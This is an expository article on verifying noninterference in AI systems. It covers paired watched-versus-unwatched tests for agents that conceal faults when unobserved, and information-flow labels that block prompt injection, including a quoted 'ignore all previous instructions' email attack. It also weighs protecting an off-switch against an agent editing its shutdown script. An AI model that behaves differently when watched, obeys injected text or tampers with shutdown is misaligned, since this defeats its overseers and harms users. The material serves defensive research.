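A network with n neurons of this kind can have 2ⁿ cases, and two copies can have 4ⁿ. ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is a standard benchmark for verification tools. Each of its networks has 300 such neurons, so a pair could have 2⁶⁰⁰ cases. Tools avoid most of the splitting by calculating bounds on z. If a neuron's z stays positive for all permitted inputs, the neuron is always on and needs no split. This helps most when the requirement covers a small region around one input. Fewer neurons are always on or always off over the whole input space, so global requirements are harder to verify.

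Global robustness, the requirement that nearly equal inputs get the same answer, also needs a careful definition. If a network's score varies continuously and the network can answer both "yes" and "no", some nearly equal inputs lie on opposite sides of its threshold, so the network violates the requirement. One fix is to compare only inputs about which the network is confident.

The tool is hard to apply to a language model because of the model's size and because it would need a formula for when two prompts set the same task. The method is better suited to a small controller with the watcher's presence as one of its input variables.

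### Training towards a hyperproperty

Developers can also try to build the requirement in during training. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from numerical rewards. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid. The firefighter must put out every fire, and the medic must reach every victim. Both must stay within communication range, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put the fire out. The formula has the form ∀π∃π'. ψ, so for every path of the firefighter, the medic must have a suitable path.

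The method has three steps:

1. Replace "there is a π'" with a function that gives a π' for each π, known as a Skolem function. The medic's policy has to learn this function.
2. Turn ψ into a score. A condition x < c scores c − x, and "not" reverses the sign. "And" and "always" take the lowest score of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest.
3. Use the score of the runs so far as the reward in an ordinary learning algorithm.

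For example, suppose two agents must reach their goals and never share a cell. Reaching a goal scores 1 minus the distance to it, and staying apart scores the distance between the agents minus 1. If both agents reach their goals but pass each other in adjacent cells, the three scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the overall score is 0.

The learned policy picks each step of π' based on what has happened in π so far, so it cannot supply a witness that depends on the future of π, even when the formula is true.

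Hsu and colleagues ran this collision task on four maps with an existing algorithm, CQ-learning. They compared their version with plain CQ-learning and with a version that had a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions. The table shows averages after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Steps: plain | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: plain | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
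|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 17.4 | 7.58 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 75.2 | 11.90 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 11.50 | 12.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 33.46 | 23.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HypRL's agents reached the goals much faster on three maps. But on ISR and Pentagon they still collided, although the formula forbids collisions. They averaged slightly more collisions there than agents with plain CQ-learning, but the standard errors are too large to show that HypRL was worse. Only the shield prevented all collisions on every map.

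In the wildfire task on a 3 × 3 grid, HypRL took 144 steps on average to rescue the victims, compared with 787 for the same learning algorithm with hand-designed rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid, HypRL took about 8,060 steps, while the algorithm with hand-designed rewards did not finish within 10,000.

HypRL's agents see the whole situation. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that see only part of it and act separately. The medic can no longer see the firefighter's path, so a second network learns to predict it from the medic's own history. The guarantee that the best policies maximise the chance of satisfying the formula assumes that these predictions are accurate.

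Most tests of HyPOLE used battles from the video game StarCraft II. On one of the hardest maps, it won up to about 60% of battles, while the same algorithm with the benchmark's usual reward won less than 5%. The formula required the agents to hold a narrow passage, so some of the gain probably came from that tactical advice. Changing a ∀∀ formula to ∀∃ helped on some tasks. In one wildfire scenario, training converged after 500,000 steps instead of 800,000.

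When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of a formula that encouraged agents to shoot at enemies, the agents won almost no battles. Training an agent only on the observation requirement could fail in the same way, because the concealer would get a perfect score.

### Why a high score is not a proof

The reward is an average over runs, so it can be high despite violations. In the collision task, suppose one pair of agents always passes in adjacent cells and scores 0 every time. Another pair keeps at least two cells apart in 90% of runs, scoring 1, and collides in the other 10%, scoring −1, for an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If training maximises the average score of complete runs, it will select the second pair, even though only that pair collides.

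A witness can also hide violations. In an example from Rafieioskouei and colleagues, a firefighter and a medic each have two possible runs, and they must stay close until the firefighter reaches a certain cell. For each of the firefighter's runs, at least one of the medic's runs satisfies this rule, so the ∀∃ formula holds with probability 1. The ∀∀ version holds with probability 0.75, because one of the four pairs breaks the rule. If each agent picked a run at random, independently of the other, they would break the rule a quarter of the time.

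Even a perfect score covers only the runs that occurred in training, and it depends on scoring functions that Hsu and colleagues wrote by hand from the formulas. A proof still requires checking the finished policy, for example with two copies of the network.

### What paired tests can establish

If a policy is too large for this, evaluators can run it on the same task twice, once watched and once unwatched, and count how often its behaviour differs. Suppose first that the agent is deterministic and that it diverges on a proportion d of tasks. The probability of seeing no divergence in n independent pairs is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

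d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the source of the earlier 95% bound of about 0.1% for 3,000 clean runs. Here it limits the proportion of tasks on which the agent diverges. A single divergence in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. An agent that does a million tasks could still diverge on a thousand of them without exceeding the 0.1% bound.

The bound applies only to tasks drawn from the same distribution as the test. Suppose the agent diverges on every task involving payroll, and these make up one in 2,000 test tasks. It has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 pairs, but if payroll makes up a fifth of its real work, it will diverge on a fifth of its real tasks. The bound also requires independent pairs. Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't produce them, because an agent that behaves consistently on one task may not do so on another.

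If an agent acts at random, a single pair of runs proves nothing, because the runs can differ or match by chance. The table shows how often each of four agents acts differently when watched than when unwatched, in pairs of runs that both have a fault. In the shared-seed column, both runs use the same random numbers. The second agent conceals when its random number, between 0 and 1, is below its probability of concealing.

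| Agent | Conceals when unwatched | Conceals when watched | Pairs that differ, separate seeds | Pairs that differ, shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Conceals more when unwatched | 60% | 40% | 52% | 20% |
| Tosses a secret fair coin, then checks for a watcher | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Switcher | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With separate seeds, the first three agents look almost the same. A shared seed removes the ordinary randomness and shows whether the watcher's presence would have changed a particular run. The third agent meets probabilistic noninterference exactly but fails the shared-seed test every time, as it did earlier when its toss was held fixed. Evaluators therefore need to decide whether they require probabilistic noninterference or unchanged behavior in each run under a shared seed.

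Shared seeds are less useful for language models. The watched and unwatched prompts contain different words, which can shift the token probabilities slightly. Once one token differs, the texts diverge and the same random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices. An evaluator can instead sample many responses in each condition and compare their distributions, for example by measuring how often the model refuses.

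Measuring the difference between the two refusal probabilities takes far more runs. If the model refuses about half the time, measuring the difference to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 runs in each condition, and to within 0.1 points takes about 1.9 million. Fewer runs are enough if a random agent produces no differing pairs. The difference between the two probabilities is never larger than the rate at which pairs differ, so the 3/n bound applies to it too.

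An average over many tasks can also hide opposite effects. If a model refuses more often under observation on half of its tasks and less often on the other half, its overall refusal rate may not change. To detect these effects, the evaluator has to compare the distributions task by task, with enough runs for each.

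## Noninterference guarantees for software built around language models

A paired test of a language model gives only statistical evidence about its behaviour. Researchers have proved more about the program around the model, which assembles its prompts, runs its tools and controls how its answers are used. The proofs assume nothing about what the model does with the text it receives, so they hold even if the model is malicious.

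The main reason for this work is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise a user's emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Training and filters make a model less likely to obey such an instruction, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

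### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches a label to every value a program handles. The label records who may read the value (confidentiality) and whether an attacker could have written or altered it (integrity). A simple scheme has two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted, and a value can have one, both or neither. A value computed from others gets all of their marks. Before a tool call that could do harm, the program checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might forbid sending an email whose text is marked U.

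Anything in a language model's prompt can affect its answer, so the simplest rule gives the answer every mark in the conversation that produced it. Once the assistant in the example has read the attacker's email, its conversation has the mark U, and the program refuses to send email to outside addresses, without having to recognise the injection.

### A meeting reminder

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces the labels through a similar task. Alice asks her assistant to find an email from Bob and send him a reminder about their meeting. An attacker has added a postscript to the email, in Bob's name, asking for a cancellation note instead.

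An ordinary agent does everything in one conversation. After it reads the email, the conversation is labeled U, and the model writes the message with the postscript still in its context. When Garby and colleagues ran this agent without a policy, it sent Bob the cancellation. A policy against untrusted subjects and bodies would have blocked that message, but it would also have blocked the correct reminder in a run without an attack, because the labels depend on where text comes from, not what it contains.

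A second agent writes its whole plan before it reads any email. The plan is a short program that fetches the email, gets the sender's address from a quarantined conversation, and sends that address a reminder whose wording is already in the plan. The table shows the labels at the point when the program checks the message.

| Part of the message | One conversation | Plan written first |
|---|---|---|
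| Recipient | U | U |
| Subject | U | no mark |
| Body | U | no mark |
| Policy on subject and body | refuses | allows |

The reminder goes out despite the postscript. The attacker cannot change its wording, because the plan set it before the email arrived. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return a different address, since this policy does not restrict the recipient.

### The LLMbda theorem

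Garby and colleagues prove that labels give this kind of protection in every program written in LLMbda, a small language they designed for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built on functions, with four features:

- Conversations: a program can send the model a message, receive a response, clear the conversation, or work in a temporary copy of it.
- Generated code: the model's response can be a program, which then runs.
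- Labels: a program can label a value, test its label, or stop the run if the label breaks a policy.
- Endorsement: a program can deliberately remove the mark U from a value.

LLMbda also tracks information revealed by which branch a program takes. Suppose a variable "rich" starts as true, and a program sets it to false if a secret bank balance is below some limit. If the system marks a variable as secret only when an assignment runs, "rich" stays unmarked for a wealthy customer, and the program can then email an attacker that she is rich. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, an earlier system for protecting agents. In LLMbda, a program can overwrite only the conversation, and the run stops if a branch that depends on a secret changes a public conversation.

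The theorem concerns an observer who sees only values up to a certain label. Take two starting situations that look the same to her, such as two mailboxes that differ only in emails she cannot see. Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the probabilities that a run finishes and she sees x. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

μ₀(x) ≤ ω(x) and μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x.

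If every run finishes, μ₀ and μ₁ each sum to 1, so both must equal ω. The observer then sees the same distribution in both situations, which is probabilistic noninterference.

### What a stopped run reveals

The theorem is "termination-insensitive", meaning that it lets a secret affect how often runs never finish or stop at a failed check. Suppose a program always answers "done" for one value of a secret, but for the other value answers "done" half of the time and gets stuck the rest of the time. The theorem permits this because ω can give "done" a probability of 1. If the program instead answered "done" 60% of the time and "failed" 40% of the time for the second value, ω would need a total probability of at least 1.4, so the theorem rules this out.

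Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between μ₀ and μ₁ (half the sum of their differences) is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the permitted example, the distance and the average probability are both 0.25.

A program that always finishes for one value of a one-bit secret and never for the other reveals the secret. A single bit may not matter much, but a loop that restarts the program after each failure can extract a long secret one bit at a time. CaMeL has such a retry loop outside the part that tracks labels. In LLMbda the retry loop can be part of the labelled program, but the theorem covers only one run, so an unlabelled loop around LLMbda would reintroduce the leak.

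### Assumptions and machine checking

The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the model's responses depend only on the conversation so far. It holds regardless of how well the model behaves or what code it writes. A model service that remembered earlier conversations would break the assumption, because information could then pass from one conversation to another without its label. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas real agents use outside tools.

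Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step. They proved the noninterference theorem and a version that allows endorsement. They also proved that the interpreter that runs the agents matches the mathematical definition of the language, assuming that the model's responses are independent random draws. The proofs do not cover the network call to the model or the choice of labels. A developer who forgets to mark incoming email as untrusted therefore gets no protection from attackers who write emails.

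Endorsement cannot make secrets leak, as the second version of the theorem shows, but it weakens protection against untrusted data. If a program endorses an attacker's text, later checks treat that text as trusted.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks for agents with injected instructions. Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on its banking section, which has 16 tasks and 9 attacks. Like the second email agent, this one writes a plan first, and it practises on invented data so that its corrections do not depend on untrusted text. Over three repetitions with three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent endorsed what it read. Without endorsement the attack fails, but the agent also can't pay a legitimate bill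 from a file.

In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that the plan would never contain. Writing the plan first is enough to stop these attacks, so only the other 47 combinations test the labels. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the LLMbda agent completed 75% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on.

Costa and colleagues tested their system, FIDES, on AgentDojo in 2025. FIDES stores untrusted or secret tool results in variables that the planning model cannot read. If the planner needs to know something about a variable, a quarantined model can return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the benchmark. With the policy checks on, it completed more tasks on average than a basic planner, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning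 model o1. Without the checks, attacks succeeded against every planner they tried, including FIDES.

For secrets, FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers the copying of secrets but not choices based on them. It therefore allows an agent to send one fixed message if a secret is "yes" and another if it is "no", because the agent never copies the secret. Costa and colleagues consider the guarantee sufficient to stop most practical injection attacks.

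### Recovering from a refusal

Labels normally gain marks without losing any, so an agent that has read one untrusted web page may be unable to use its email tool for the rest of the task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a tool call is refused. Depending on the reason for the refusal, the agent might complete a missing step, get approval for that one call, or have an approved tool remove the sensitive part of the data. It can also read risky material in a temporary branch.

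For example, a support agent may need to read a public web page before it updates an internal database. It opens a branch that reads the page and can return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component, the last two chosen from fixed lists. The main conversation receives these three values, and the system discards everything else. An instruction injected into the page can still make the branch return the wrong severity, so the people who deploy the agent have to decide whether to trust the values.

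An earlier system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by showing the model the labels and policies. Kravchenko and colleagues write that the agent can then plan around the policies and choose between endorsing data and asking a person for approval.

On Bench-Corp, a benchmark of office tasks created by APPA's developers, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. The developers also set up two configurations of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of tasks, with attacks succeeding in 26% to 35% of runs. These results are weak evidence of how FIDES performs in general, because the policies in those configurations did not express several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests. With one model, removing APPA's recovery suggestions reduced its completion rate to 35%, and removing its branches reduced it to 56.5%, but no attack succeeded in either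 case.

Kravchenko and colleagues do not claim "general noninterference for arbitrary agent systems", because their approvals and transformations release information on purpose.

### Why checking each action is not enough

Many agent frameworks check whether each tool call is acceptable by itself. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cannot enforce some of the limits users set. Its example is an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why she is busy. The same slots are free in two runs, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in one run and a confidential interview in the other. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, yet the assistant offers slot 10 in the first and slot 11 in the second, so its offer depends on the secret.

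The requirement is a 2-safety property that any single run satisfies, so a monitor that sees one run at a time cannot raise an alarm without risking a false one. Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to approve or block the assistant's actions one by one. With no second run for comparison, eight models approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in 3. When the same models saw both runs, eight reported the problem in all 30 trials, and one reported it in 17 of the 30.

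A monitor can prevent some failures of this kind just by remembering earlier actions. In 22 of 60 runs of another experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-30B disclosed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was permitted by itself. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced the number of such runs to 20, while one that kept a running total reduced it to zero.

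Label systems can prevent the leak in the scheduling example, but they also raise false alarms. Once the model's conversation contains the reasons slots are busy, LLMbda marks every offer as secret, including offers that don't depend on those reasons. A policy against sending secrets to colleagues then blocks every offer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, call probabilistic noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim". They consider add-on skills for agents, which often combine code with written instructions for the model. Two email skills may have identical code, but one may tell the model to use a fixed template and the other to include a password. A review that cannot distinguish the two must leave later checks in place for both, so PACE checks each call immediately before it runs. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and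 tied for lowest in 14. Its guarantees cover only the paths and effects that its records represent, and its search for secrets in outgoing text can miss a paraphrase or translation. The tested version can also restore calls that one of its checks has blocked, so the full guarantee does not apply to it.

### Withholding the input

A system can avoid false alarms and comparisons between runs by never giving the agent the information it must not use. Secure multi-execution does this by running a program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the low copy gets the real low inputs and a dummy value for each high input, and the system releases only that copy's low outputs. The high copy gets all the real inputs, and the system releases only that copy's high outputs. The released low outputs cannot depend on the high inputs, because the copy that produced them never received any.

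In the scheduling example, the low copy would receive only the free slots and would write to the colleagues. The high copy would receive the whole calendar and write notes for the user alone. Pandey and colleagues point out that this requires an extra execution and loses any benefit the withheld information would have brought. For instance, the low copy has no information about whether a busy slot contains something easy to move.

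The same method works for the observation requirement in the fault example. If the model receives the fault f but not the watcher flag w, it chooses its action with the same probabilities whether or not it is watched, so even a model trained to behave like the switcher cannot do so. If the model does receive w, marked S, its report is also marked S. A reporting tool that accepts only public data would reject that report, even from a model that behaves like the reporter.

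### The watcher and the off-switch as labelled items

Suppose the operators of a real agent keep a record of which sessions are tests and mark it S. If two sessions differ only in this record, then by the LLMbda theorem the agent's public actions can differ only through how often the program fails to finish. This guarantee would cover an agent that finds the record in a settings file or through a tool, or that writes code to look for it.

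The guarantee would not cover the cues by which language models usually recognise tests, such as an exam format or an obviously simulated database. These cues are part of the task, which is unmarked, so the theorem allows the agent to respond to them. Marking the task S (secret) as well would be safer, but every action based on it would then be secret, and the program would have to refuse all public actions.

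Developers could mark everything the model writes as U and have the off-switch's shutdown controller accept only settings and commands without that mark. As long as nobody endorsed the model's text, the theorem would then guarantee that the text could not change the controller's settings through any route inside the program. This would stop an agent from editing the shutdown script or forging a command to cancel a shutdown. Because the theorem is termination-insensitive, the agent might still be able to make the program hang before it processes a press of the off-switch. Developers could avoid this by running the controller separately.

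The overseer is outside the program too. If she presses the switch after reading the agent's report, the strictest labelling would mark her command U, and the controller would refuse it. Developers would have to endorse her commands, and the theorem would then no longer limit how the agent's reports affect those commands. The concealer would also pass every check, because it does not touch the switch.
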